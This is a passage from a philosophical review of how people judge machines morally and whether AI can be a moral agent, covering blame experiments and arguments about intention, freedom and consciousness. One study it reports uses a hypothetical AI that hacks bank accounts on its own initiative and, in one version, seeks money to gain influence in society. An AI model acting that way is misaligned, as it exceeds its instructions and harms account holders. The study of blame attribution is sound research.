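| Human | 0.182 | −0.163 | 0.513 |
| Machine | 0.345 | −0.168 | 0.303 |

Suppose people come to see a very harmful action (H = 0.9) as deliberate instead of accidental, so that I rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Wrongness then changes by (B2 + B3·H) multiplied by 0.8, the rise in intention.

- For a human, this is (−0.163 + 0.513 × 0.9) × 0.8, or about 0.24.
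- For a machine, it is (−0.168 + 0.303 × 0.9) × 0.8, or about 0.08.

So the same change in perceived intention makes about three times as much difference to the judgement of a person.

When the action does little harm (H = 0.2), the same rise in intention lowers its judged wrongness by about 0.05 for a human and 0.09 for a machine. The scale runs from right to wrong, and some of the low-harm stories describe good deeds, such as correcting an unfair hiring process, which people are likely to judge more favorably when they are done on purpose. In the formula, greater intention makes an action seem more wrong only once harm passes about 0.32 for a human and about 0.55 for a machine.

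Hidalgo and colleagues summarized their findings as "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes". Their formula supports this for accidents. If perceived intention (I) stays at 0.1 and harm rises from 0.2 to 0.9, wrongness rises by about 0.16 for a human and 0.26 for a machine. But when people think an action was deliberate, the outcome affects their judgment of humans and machines about equally. With I at 0.9, the same increase in harm adds about 0.45 for a human and 0.43 for a machine.

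Hidalgo wrote in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* that intent is irrelevant when people judge machines. This goes further than his own formula, in which intent affects judgments of machines, though much less than judgments of humans.

The researchers acknowledged the model's weaknesses and called one of its assumptions "heroic", meaning that even people who rely on it would consider it untrue. The model treats harm and intention as inputs to the judgement of wrongness, but telling people that a machine had acted changed how harmful, intentional and wrong they thought the action was. The model also leaves out the kind of wrong involved, although people tended to judge machines more harshly than humans in stories about physical injury and less harshly in stories about unfairness. All the participants lived in the United States and were reacting to written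 descriptions. They answered before AI agents became common, so attitudes may have changed.

*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) used the same formula with 625 people in the United Kingdom. Harm again counted for more when the agent was a machine, but this time intention made actions seem more wrong even when they did little harm. With harm (H) at 0.2, raising intention from 0.1 to 0.9 added about 0.33 to wrongness for a human and 0.20 for a machine. The most likely reason for the difference from the earlier study is that all nine stories were about something going wrong, whereas the earlier set included good deeds. Intention also affected judgements of machines more than the earlier figures suggest.

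The British participants all read about a character called Alice, who was either a human or a machine. The machine versions varied in their ability to plan and act and in their ability to feel. Giving the machine more ability to plan and act made people judge it more as they judged humans, but giving it more ability to feel did not. Smith held that only something that can feel can be a complete object of gratitude or resentment. The participants seem not to have needed a machine to feel in order to judge its actions as they would a person's, though rating an action as wrong isn't the same as resenting whoever did it.

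### A robot that knew

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested with 513 participants whether people judge machines only by results or also by what the machines knew. Their story is about a farm where "Jarvis" uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that can make its own decisions. Jarvis either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Then either a dry season makes many local people ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody is harmed.

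Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution had by far the largest effect on blame, for the robot as well as for the human and the company. It also had the largest effect on wrongness. People judged the action wrong if Jarvis knew and not wrong if he didn't, and it made little difference whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot.

The one difference was that when people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than they blamed the employee or the company. They even tended to blame it less than when the rain had prevented any harm, which Stuart and Kneer called an "inverse outcome effect". The evidence for this effect is fairly weak, because the difference was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution and wasn't significant when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible,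 while people have less reason to look beyond the robot if nobody has been hurt.

Participants might have meant "knew" only loosely, as people say that a thermostat knows the room is cold. To check, Stuart and Kneer offered more cautious wordings on the same screen, including "knew" in quotation marks and "had information". Participants didn't prefer these for the robot, which is good evidence that they weren't speaking more loosely about it than about the employee. But the researchers offered no such choice for "blame", which can mean just identifying a cause, as when someone blames the weather for a late train.

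These findings fit poorly with the idea that people judge machines by outcomes. This may be partly because Stuart and Kneer told readers what the robot knew, while readers of the American stories often had to guess what a machine intended. People may judge machines differently from persons mainly because they are unsure what machines know or intend. If so, telling people more about a machine should make them judge it more as they would a person. This is roughly what happened when Alice became better at planning.

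In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), Kneer and Christen asked 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany about a pilot who bombs soldiers trying to surrender. The pilot was an experienced human in one version and an autonomous system in the other. Participants gave the action similar wrongness ratings in both versions, with no reliable difference, though this doesn't prove that there is none.

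In other stories, people blame the machine more than the person. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, asked 195 students about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person. On a scale of 100, the students gave an AI 44 for blame and a railway worker 32. Whether the agent diverted the trolley made no difference to the blame. When the only way to save the five was to push a man off a footbridge, another group of students based their judgments on whether the agent pushed him, not on whether the agent was a human or an AI.

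Results can vary even for a single dilemma. The psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues reported in 2015 that people blamed a human more for diverting the trolley, and a robot more for failing to. When Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people, they found a slight difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. Results this mixed do not justify saying that people are generally harsher or more lenient towards machines.

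### Who sets the goal and who chooses the means

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) separated having a goal from choosing how to reach it, which none of the experiments above did. They used a story about an AI system that steals money by hacking bank accounts. In one version, a user tells the AI to make money by hacking the accounts. In another, the user asks it only to make money, and the AI decides to hack the accounts. In a third, the AI also sets the goal, reasoning that money would increase its influence in society. Between 52 and 56 people judged each version.

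The researchers then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. The table gives average blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to hack accounts | 47 | 87 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 74 | 50 |
| AI chooses both goal and hacking | 73 | 49 |
| AI tells human to hack accounts | 57 | 87 |
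| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 26 | 94 |

Blame for the AI rose from 47 to 74 when it chose the means, and no further when it chose the goal as well. If people thought a moral agent differs from an instrument by supplying its own end, they should have blamed the AI that decided to pursue influence more than the one that was only trying to carry out a request. They didn't, so choosing the means seems to have mattered more to the participants than the origin of the goal.

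This result may depend on the story, in which the user's goal of making money was innocent and all the wrongdoing lay in the hacking. Someone who chooses a wicked means to an innocent end has already shown that they don't care enough about the people it will hurt, as the murderous doctor did. Setting the goal might matter more in a story where the goal was wicked and the means were harmless. The study also had only about fifty people in each group, so it could have missed a small difference.

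The role swap shows how much it still mattered whether the agent was a human or a machine. Participants gave a human who hacked the accounts on instructions 87 for blame, and an AI that did the same 47. When the hacker chose the means, the ratings were 94 and 74, so the gap halved. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to depart from its instructions. A human ordered to rob a bank can refuse, so carrying out the order looks like a decision to take part.

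In two further experiments, they changed the story around the AI. Adding a developer who had neglected safety testing reduced blame for the user but left judgements of the AI largely unaffected. They also described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In the version where the AI chose the means, this description reduced blame for the user from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing.

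All these figures concern one kind of crime and come from participants in the United Kingdom and the United States, who had nothing at stake. People may not act in line with what they say about responsibility. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants could spend points worth real money to punish people who had behaved selfishly after taking advice. They punished less if the advice had been selfish and more if it had favoured helping others. The source of the advice, AI or human, affected how responsible they thought the selfish person was, but not how much they punished.

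### Praise for machines

People praise and blame one another so differently that how they blame a machine is a poor guide to how they would praise it. Even a general survey of opinions about AI can leave praise out. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), 975 Americans rated 26 things, including animals, a corporation and 14 AI systems. The AI rated highest for moral agency was a self-driving Tesla, which scored about the same as a chimpanzee but lower than a corporation or an adult human. The researchers measured moral agency by asking how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person and whether it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome, but they didn't ask whether it could deserve credit for a good one.

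In some of Hidalgo and colleagues' stories, a person or a machine does good by discovering and correcting bias in hiring, promotion or university admissions. Participants judged these corrections more morally right and more intentional when a person made them. People seem to give a machine less credit for the same good result, and one plausible reason is that they doubt it meant to do good.

This fits the idea that moral approval depends on a motive, though it doesn't show that participants felt only approval of fitness towards the machine. People can praise an apple, as J. J. C. Smart pointed out, so someone who rates an AED's praiseworthiness six out of seven might mean only that it works extremely well. A better experiment would ask separately whether the device worked well, whether participants felt grateful to it, and whether it deserved credit. It would also need a machine that chooses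 the same patient for different reasons. If participants gave the machine more credit for choosing the patient because she was most in danger than because her insurer paid best, they would be treating it much as they treat the two bystanders.

Such an experiment should also vary the machine's knowledge and aims separately. Otherwise it would repeat the ambiguity in the stories about the skier, which use a change in belief as a substitute for a change in intention.

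### When the judges disagree

Even perfect data on how people judge wouldn't settle whether they judge correctly. Sun Yao sprays insecticide, believing that her neighbour is out, and he goes into toxic shock. Someone who imagines being the neighbour gives more weight to the poisoning than an onlooker does. To decide which of them is right about what she deserves, we would need a reason to think that imagining the injury distorts judgement, or that the onlooker has missed something.

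Experiments can still expose judgements that are hard to defend. For example, people who blame a user less because a story describes his AI as two components are probably making a mistake. The ratings show that people judge this way, but we think it's a mistake on moral grounds, because we can't see how the number of components could bear on what the user did wrong.

The researchers mostly accept this limit. Knobe accepted that side effects might be unintentional even if people ordinarily call them intentional, and Hidalgo and colleagues said their book was about how humans judge machines, not how they should. Stuart and Kneer also accept that blaming machines might be a mistake, but they point out that public opinion often decides who counts as blameworthy, so a widespread habit of blaming machines would eventually matter morally and legally.

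A habit of blaming machines would have consequences, but these don't make the blame correct. Kneer and Christen warn that people who blame a machine may excuse the humans responsible for it, and that manufacturers might encourage this, which is a danger only because people can blame the wrong thing.

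## Arguments over whether a machine can be a moral agent

Blaming a machine is a mistake unless machines can be moral agents. Philosophers who reject this possibility usually argue that machines lack something every moral agent needs, such as ends of their own, free choice, the ability to act for reasons, or consciousness. Some of them mean only that the machines of their day lacked it, which is much easier to show than that no machine could ever have it.

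### Ends that somebody else supplied

Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, argues that computers "are not and can never be" moral agents in their own right. She starts from a standard account of action, on which an agent's mental states cause a bodily movement that can help or harm someone. She grants that a computer's internal states cause outward behaviour that helps and harms people. But she thinks a computer lacks mental states, and in particular an "intending to act". She gives the example of two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about Mary. Both want to stop her from doing something reprehensible, and both see a gun. Only John shoots, because only he forms an intending to act, which she attributes to his freedom.

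Johnson doesn't think computers are morally neutral. She calls them "moral entities", which form part of what people do without being agents themselves. A landmine may kill a child years after a war, when nobody else is near it and nobody ever wanted to kill that child. The mine still differs morally from a falling rock, because its designers made it to explode under pressure and soldiers chose where to put it. She says the same of a program that spreads a worm across the internet and learns better ways of breaking into computers as it goes. The designer and user may not know what methods it will find, but they took that risk when they made and released it.

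This seems right about the landmine and probably about the worm. Her case against all possible machines is weaker. To the suggestion that some learning machines are non-deterministic and therefore free, she answers that we have no way of knowing whether they are free in the way humans are. That is a reason to doubt that machines could be moral agents, but it doesn't rule it out. She also admits that human freedom, as she understands it, is somewhat mysterious. J. J. C. Smart would have been more critical of this idea of freedom. If John and Jack are alike in every relevant respect and only one of them shoots, he would have attributed the difference to chance.

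Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, makes a similar objection without relying on this kind of freedom. He allows that machines may choose their actions, but thinks they have an excuse because their designers predetermined the beliefs and desires behind those choices.

The obvious reply is that people don't choose their first beliefs and desires either. The willing bystander's parents may have deliberately brought her up to help strangers, and evolution gave her a nervous system that makes her alarmed when a man collapses. If she still deserves credit, then getting an end from somebody else doesn't by itself rule out credit for pursuing it.

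Johnson's defenders could answer that parents have much less control over a child than an engineer has over a machine, because the child can resist them, and that evolution has no purposes. Philosophers of free will have invented cases without this difference, in which someone shapes a person as thoroughly as an engineer shapes a machine.

### Professor Plum and Ernie

In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), Derk Pereboom described four versions of a story in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for personal advantage. In each version Plum acts on desires he endorses, and he would not have killed her if his reasons had been different enough.

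1. Neuroscientists control his reasoning from moment to moment by a kind of radio, and make it selfish.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly, and have left him alone since.
3. His family and community trained him to reason selfishly when he was too young to resist.
4. He had a normal upbringing in a deterministic world, and ordinary causes made him selfish.

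Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not responsible when the neuroscientists control him by radio. He then argues that no difference between one version and the next is large enough to make Plum responsible, so Plum isn't responsible even after a normal upbringing.

Alfred Mele's *Free Will and Luck* (2006) contains a neater case. A goddess, Diana, assembles a zygote in a deterministic world. She chooses its exact constitution because she has worked out that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who in thirty years will do a particular thing she wants done. Diana never interferes again. Ernie grows up with excellent self-control, deliberates carefully, and does what she planned. Mele presented this as a challenge to compatibilists, who hold that people can be responsible even if determinism is true. They have to say either that Ernie is responsible or that he differs in some important way from other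 people in the same world.

Ernie is much like a machine whose designer got exactly what she wanted. If he is responsible, a designer can settle all of an agent's ends without giving the agent an excuse. If he isn't, and nobody else in a deterministic world is either, people may have the same problem as the machine. The objection works against machines in particular only if Ernie has an excuse that his neighbours lack, and the only candidate seems to be Diana's purpose in creating him. But if lightning had assembled the same zygote by accident, the resulting Ernie would have the same thoughts and do the same thing for the same reasons. It is hard to believe that he would deserve blame and Diana's Ernie would not.

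The origin of an end can still matter in other ways. When the neuroscientists control Plum by radio, it is natural to think they are killing Ms White through him, as an operator might act through a remote-controlled robot. The origin also affects who else is responsible. If Diana made Ernie to have someone murdered, she is a murderer, but Ernie needn't be less guilty as a result, just as an assassin is no less guilty for having been hired.

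Unlike the landmine, Plum and Ernie can reconsider what they are trying to do. Carissa Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, gives the example of algorithms that find customers for expensive, low-quality colleges by looking in poor districts for people who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. The algorithms can't ask whether it is right to prey on such people, or resign, as a human recruiter with the same instructions could. The recruiter's goal also came from an employer, so the important difference is the recruiter's ability to question it.

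Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, sets a similar threshold for a machine to have an ethics of its own and not just one its designers imposed. The machine would have to derive its own moral principles, intend to act on them, and revise them when it found them inconsistent. Changing its behaviour to earn more reward in training wouldn't count as revision. Requiring it to derive its principles seems too strict, because most people learned from somebody else that stealing is wrong. Requiring it to be able to revise them is more plausible.

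Lu's main analogy doesn't quite support this, though. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, discovered strategies that professional players went on to study, and Lu thinks this made it reasonable to credit the program with an understanding of the game. But AlphaGo discovered new means to a fixed end, winning at Go, and couldn't have concluded that some other end was better.

Pereboom would not accept that the ability to revise one's ends makes an agent deserve blame in the basic sense. Plum has that ability in all four versions of the case, and Diana could have foreseen every change of heart Ernie would have. Anyone who accepts Pereboom's argument will say that neither people nor machines deserve such blame. For everyone else, the ability is a better test of moral agency than the origin of the ends, provided that the agent can use it for moral reasons, so a machine that changed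 its goals at random, or whenever an operator typed in new ones, wouldn't pass.

### Choosing between alternatives

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, offers a much less mysterious account of freedom than Johnson's. He thinks that anything has free will if it meets three conditions:

1. Intentional agency: it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: it has more than one course of action open to it.
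3. Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List tests whether something has these features by asking whether we need to attribute them to it to explain its behaviour well. He adapts this test from Daniel Dennett, who held that anything whose behaviour we can usefully predict in detail by attributing beliefs and desires to it is, by definition, an intentional system. For List, a successful explanation is only evidence that the system really has the features, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

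List argues that a computer running a deterministic program can have alternatives at the level of its beliefs and goals, though not at the level of its circuits. The state of the circuits settles what the computer does next, but a description of its beliefs and goals leaves out most of that detail, so several actions may be compatible with it. He says the same about people and their brains. Critics may suspect that the alternatives come merely from describing things vaguely. List answers that our best explanations of human action, such as why people vote as they do, refer to beliefs and goals and assume that people have options.

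He understands causal control in a similar way. Someone's intention to vote "yes" controls the raising of her arm if her arm would have stayed down without the intention, and would still have gone up with it in slightly different circumstances. The exact state of her neurons is too specific to control the movement, because many other states would also have raised her arm.

The test includes great apes, well-organised corporations and possibly some AI systems. It excludes sleepwalkers. It also excludes thermostats and ordinary AEDs, because a mechanical explanation of what they do is simpler and just as good. The choosing machine might qualify if its engineers could make sense of the order in which it treated patients only by asking what it was trying to achieve.

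List also wants to exclude chess computers, but his test seems less reliable for them. He says we could describe a chess computer without mentioning choice, as a rule that leads from each position to the next. But the only practical way to state this rule is to say that the computer picks the move that scores best by its own measure, and List admits in a note that this may not eliminate choice. People who play against a strong chess program think about what it is trying to do, because no other explanation helps them. If that is enough for free will, chess programs have it, and if it isn't, it is unclear why another machine should have free will just because it is too complicated for us to explain mechanically.

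A chimpanzee would pass this test, so it is far too weak to establish moral agency, and List doesn't claim that it does. He thinks free will is necessary for moral responsibility, which also requires the capacity for moral thought. Jen Semler's doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), disputes even the modest conclusion. It argues that existing AI systems don't act intentionally, because they have no mental states, although future ones might.

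### Acting for the right reasons

A machine could choose freely in List's sense and still not choose for a reason that deserves moral credit. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015, as part of a case against autonomous weapons, that machines can't act for reasons of any kind. László Bernáth quotes the central passage in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?* (2021). They say that an agent needs a belief, a desire or some similar attitude to act for a reason, and that AI has none. In their view, AI can imitate moral behaviour, but it can't take a child's suffering as a reason to act, because it only gives the response that its list of rules determines.

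Few of today's AI systems follow a written list of moral rules. Purves and his co-authors argue that morality can't be codified, so nobody could write an adequate list. Semler replies that this is a problem with one way of programming machines, and that a moral machine needn't follow a rulebook any more than a person does.

Véliz's version of the objection still applies despite the change in technology. A programmer who doesn't want a machine to make people suffer might instruct it not to make anyone cry. The machine would then not vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, but the machine is still pursuing a proxy for what matters, and it will eventually meet a case nobody anticipated.

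A machine that learns from examples can pick up a proxy too, and its engineers may not know which one. Suppose the choosing machine treats whoever has the lowest blood oxygen reading. Paramedics also rely on such readings, but a paramedic who notices that the sensor has slipped off a patient's finger ignores the number, because she was concerned all along with the danger to the patient. If the machine also dropped its proxies whenever they stopped being reliable signs of that danger, across a wide range of cases its designers hadn't foreseen, that would be good evidence that the danger was its reason for choosing.

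Véliz would probably say that it still had no reasons. She argues that when a robot offers to carry someone's shopping, the weight of the bags is an instruction for the robot, not a reason. She adds that people can program an algorithm but can't persuade it. That was easier to say in 2021 than it is now, when people argue with chatbots every day and often get them to change their answers, though this doesn't yet show that the chatbots are responding to reasons.

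Bernáth thinks Purves and his co-authors need the claim that recognising a reason takes conscious awareness, for instance of the child's suffering. He doesn't think the main issue is whether machines have beliefs and desires, since many philosophers regard these as dispositions to behave in certain ways, which machines can have. A robot might follow every rule of good nursing without understanding why the rules matter, whereas people know from experience what it is like to be treated rudely or neglected. If he is right, the objection about reasons depends on one about consciousness.

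### Pride, shame and pain

The consciousness at issue is what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. A creature has it if there is something it is like to be that creature, as there is something it is like to be in pain. A machine might store information and use it in reasoning without being conscious in this sense.

Kenneth Einar Himma argues that a moral agent must be able to choose freely and to know right from wrong, and that it is reasonable to think both capacities presuppose consciousness. He also holds that praise, reward, censure and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel things like pride and shame. Bernáth similarly argues that blame aims to make wrongdoers feel guilty or ashamed. He imagines blaming a woman who calmly agrees that she acted badly and promises to do better, but feels nothing. We would wonder whether blaming her had any point, since we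 could have just explained what she did wrong.

There may be no point in reproaching her further. But Bernáth adds that if she had done something evil, we would stay angry and want her to feel worse, which suggests we would still hold her responsible.

Semler makes a similar point about praise. If some kinds of praise are meant to make the recipient happy, they would be out of place with a machine that can't be happy, but the machine might still be praiseworthy for doing the right thing for the right reason. Himma's argument therefore counts much more against rewarding and punishing unconscious machines than against giving them credit. Bernáth says little about praise because he thinks misdirected blame causes far more injustice.

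Véliz's argument is harder to answer, because it concerns what an agent can understand. She imagines a philosophical zombie, a being that is physically identical to a human and behaves like one but feels nothing. If someone asks the zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, it will move. Véliz doubts that it is responding to that reason, since it has never felt pain. She thinks a moral agent must have some experience of pleasure and pain, because otherwise its "values" are only items on a list, perhaps with numbers to show their weight. She doesn't require it to have felt every kind of pain, and accepts that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

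Véliz also appeals to psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and can report what other people think is wrong, but who feel no guilt or remorse. If they aren't full moral agents, intelligence isn't enough for moral agency. But psychopaths are sentient, so this doesn't show that sentience is necessary. Véliz suggests they may be less sensitive to pain than other people. Semler suggests instead that they may be bad moral agents, or that they may have trouble governing themselves rationally.

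### Semler's four capacities

*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) gives the most detailed reply to the view that a moral agent must be conscious. It argues that each of four capacities a moral agent needs could exist without any feeling.

- Action. To act intentionally, an agent needs beliefs, desires and intentions. It doesn't feel like anything to believe that Switzerland is a country, and a lecturer can want a marker for the whiteboard without any feeling of wanting.
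- Moral concepts. An agent could know that creatures in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. It would lack only the knowledge of how pain feels. We also rely on this outside view when we think about other people's pain.
- Responsiveness to moral reasons. An agent has to notice what is morally relevant, treat it as counting for or against an action, and decide differently when the reasons are different. It could learn that a man is in pain because somebody tells it so.
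- Moral understanding. An agent has to be able to follow and give explanations of why something is wrong, and to apply them to new cases. People understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus without knowing what it is like to be one.

These examples all involve conscious beings, which is their weakness. The lecturer may feel nothing when she wants the marker, but it doesn't follow that something which had never felt anything could want one. Semler recognises the problem in the case of moral understanding and calls the claim that it can exist without consciousness partly speculative, since no one knows of a being that has one without the other. Semler then tries to shift the burden of proof by asking people who insist on consciousness to explain why a little experience of pain makes it possible to understand so much else.

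The challenge is fair, because someone who had never suffered anything worse than a mild toothache would meet Véliz's minimum, and people learn very little about betrayal or exile from a toothache. Véliz could answer that they do learn something indispensable from it, that what happens to a creature can matter to it. A being that had only heard about this might be like a man who has never seen a painting and knows only from critics which ones are good. A being with Semler's four capacities could still be in that position, because such a man could follow the critics' explanations and even extend them to new paintings.

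People admire the willing bystander because a stranger's life mattered to her, so the question bears directly on moral approval. Semler thinks an unconscious machine could want others to do well. It might even have fewer selfish desires, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying them. If a life matters to an agent whenever concern for it reliably governs what the agent does, even at some cost, then lives could matter to a machine. Nomy Arpaly's example of a person who goes on helping others through a severe depression gives this some support, because we don't withhold praise when the warm feelings are missing. But that person knows from experience what it is for things to go badly, which an unconscious machine would not, and nobody has yet found a case that settles the matter.

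### The argument from usefulness

Other philosophers have tried to avoid the question of consciousness by denying that responsibility is something we discover. Bernáth reconstructs what he calls the Extension Argument, chiefly from the writings of Dennett and Jaap Hage:

1. Highly developed unconscious machines and adult humans don't differ in any way that matters to responsibility.
2. If they don't, we should hold either of them responsible only if the practice does good overall.
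3. Holding unconscious machines responsible might do good overall.
4. If holding a certain kind of being responsible does good overall, then beings of that kind are responsible.
5. So unconscious machines might turn out to be morally responsible.

Hage defends the first step by saying that physical events have physical causes, so conscious intentions make no difference to what happens, even if people have them and machines don't. He also thinks it would make sense to hold a program responsible if it knew that people might hold it liable and took this into account when deciding what to do.

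Bernáth replies that the argument treats moral convictions inconsistently. Step 1 rejects, on scientific grounds, the widely shared moral conviction that consciousness matters to responsibility. Steps 2 and 4 then rely on other moral convictions that are less widely shared and also lack scientific support. A defender could say that we should trust our moral convictions until science defeats them. But then the scientific case has to be very strong, and philosophers and scientists still dispute whether conscious states cause anything.

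The fourth step has a simpler problem. People decide whether a man is responsible for an accident by asking what he knew and did beforehand, not what would happen if they blamed him. The learning device with the green button raised much the same problem for Smart. The problem doesn't affect Semler, who argues from what a machine could do and understand, not from the benefits of praising it.

### Agents without minds

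Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders think machines can be moral agents even if they have no minds. In "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004), they call something an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside prompt, and can adapt. According to the passages Véliz quotes, such an agent is morally accountable for any good or evil it is the source of. To be morally responsible as well, it would need the right intentional states. Floridi and Sanders think that philosophers who don't distinguish accountability from responsibility confuse identifying a moral agent with evaluating one.

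An ordinary AED probably isn't an agent by this standard, because it doesn't adapt. The airport's learning device does, so Floridi and Sanders could hold it accountable for the lives it saves. Holding it accountable goes further than approving of its fitness, because the measure is moral good and not the device's function. But it is less than moral approval, because it means judging the outcome morally and identifying what caused it, without giving the device credit.

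Véliz objects that tornadoes also do harm without human help, and nobody calls them moral agents. Floridi and Sanders can reply that a tornado doesn't adapt. But it is hard to see why adapting should matter so much if the device's accountability implies only that somebody should repair, retrain or remove it, as people do with unfit or dangerous artefacts.

Much of this dispute is about words. Johnson would call the same device a moral entity. Brey (2014) proposes the term "moral factor" for any part of a network that has moral implications, instead of calling artefacts moral agents. The choice of words can still have consequences. Véliz shares Kneer and Christen's worry that blaming machines excuses people, and thinks that blaming machines would encourage their makers to be reckless. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*,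 write that accountability requires a being that responds to penalties, as humans do partly because they can suffer. They call arrangements in which responsibility is lost "ethics sinks", and argue that government offices create them through the way they design their systems and can avoid them by keeping clear lines of human accountability.

Semler's thesis allows for a more demanding middle category. It distinguishes "deontic" moral agents, whose actions can be morally wrong, from "responsible" ones, who can also be responsible for what they do. On this view, any moral agent must be able to act intentionally, so being the source of harm isn't enough.

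### Decisions that may belong to people

Even if machines became full moral agents, there might be decisions they shouldn't make. Semler's thesis *Moral Agents Unlike Us* (2025) argues that it can be right to prefer a conscious moral agent to an unconscious one. In one of its examples, a mechanic has to decide whether to move a customer up the queue because she has a sick cat at home. It doesn't seem to matter whether the mechanic is a human or a machine, as long as it weighs her claim properly. But it does seem to matter in another example, where a military commander has to decide whether to send a soldier on a mission that may kill her.

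Semler explains this by two differences. An unconscious machine could wrong the soldier, but she couldn't wrong it, assuming that only conscious beings have moral status. It also couldn't feel anything for her, or feel the weight of having sent her to die. So she and the machine couldn't have the mutual trust that soldiers need. If the machine decided badly, it could admit its fault, offer compensation and change its ways, but it couldn't feel terrible about what it had done.

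Some human commanders feel very little for their soldiers either, and armies don't dismiss them for it. Semler could say that such commanders ought to feel more, and that we can reproach them, but not a machine, for feeling too little. The soldier might still prefer whichever commander was more likely to bring her back. Semler assumes that the human and the machine are equally competent, so we can't tell from the example how much extra danger it would be worth accepting to have a human commander.

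Semler's argument about juries depends less on warmth. A machine might be more impartial than a human juror, but it could never be in the defendant's place. A jury's verdict may be legitimate partly because the jurors live under the same law as the defendant and could one day stand trial themselves.

Semler concludes that we could permissibly punish an unconscious machine for things it hadn't done, since nothing we did could wrong it. This consequence of the view is hard to accept. A full moral agent would understand that the accusation was false and could say so. If it would be right to say so, we have some reason to doubt that a being could have all the duties of a moral agent but no claim to fair treatment.

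Semler also argues that delegating a moral decision to a machine that isn't a moral agent is usually wrong when the stakes are high, even if the machine is accurate, because it replaces an action with mere behaviour. Semler thinks an employee who would prefer to have a machine decide whether she loses her job may waive her claim to a human decision, but her employer may not waive it for her.

The choosing machine's patients are unconscious, so they can't waive anything, and they have no relationship with whoever treats them. They need somebody to reach them quickly and choose well, so for them the machine may be more like the mechanic than the commander. The family of the patient it leaves until last may instead want to talk to someone who made that choice and has to live with it, but the airport can only send the people who bought the machine.

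## What AI systems show about having ends of their own

The airport may well have bought its machine as an "agent". Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *(No) Separation of Concerns* that engineers and philosophers use this word differently. For engineers, an AI agent is software that carries out tasks with some independence, such as writing code and then deploying it. For philosophers, an agent is something that exercises a capacity to act, and they usually explain its actions by its intentions. A program can therefore be an agent in the engineers' sense even if no one has shown that it intends anything.

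Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, separates moral agency from legal agency, the ability to create or change rights and duties by acting. A company can make contracts and be sued in its own name, whether or not it is a moral agent. If a court one day allowed a family to sue a rescue machine, it wouldn't have to find that the machine deserved blame.

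### A test for intention

Anscombe identified intentional acts by asking "Why?", but a chatbot can give a plausible answer that doesn't explain what it did. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test that doesn't rely on asking. In its simplest version, an agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

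In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would not light the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, but he would still light it if the car were sure to burn anyway. So he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

We can make the test exact by putting numbers on what an agent wants. Suppose a rescue device assigns a value of 10 to a patient's survival and -1 to giving a shock. The patient has a 0.6 chance of surviving with a shock and a 0.1 chance without one.

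- Shocking scores 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5.
- Waiting scores 0.1 × 10 = 1.

The device therefore gives the shock. If the chance of survival were fixed at 0.6 whatever the device did, waiting would score 0.6 × 10 = 6, which beats 5. The device would then have no reason to shock, which shows that it intended survival. The shock also makes a noise, but this is a side effect. If the same noise were going to sound anyway, waiting would still score only 1, because noise doesn't affect the score.

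In general, the agent intended the outcome if

score of the action taken ≤ score of an alternative, with the outcome fixed as the action would have made it

For survival this gives 5 ≤ 6, which is true, and for the noise it gives 5 ≤ 1, which is false.

The full definition adds two refinements. First, people sometimes act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone, so Ward and colleagues allow several outcomes to be fixed together. Every outcome in the set has to be needed. Otherwise, we could add the noise to survival and count both as intended. Second, they fix an outcome only in the circumstances where doing so matters. Suppose that of every ten patients, one would live anyway, five live only because of the shock, and four die regardless. Under this definition, the device intentionally causes the survival of the five.

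The test builds on one in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). They ask in much the same way whether an agent intends to affect something, such as whether the patient lives. They add that the agent intends the best result it considers possible. By their definition, the device intends all ten patients to survive, including the four who die.

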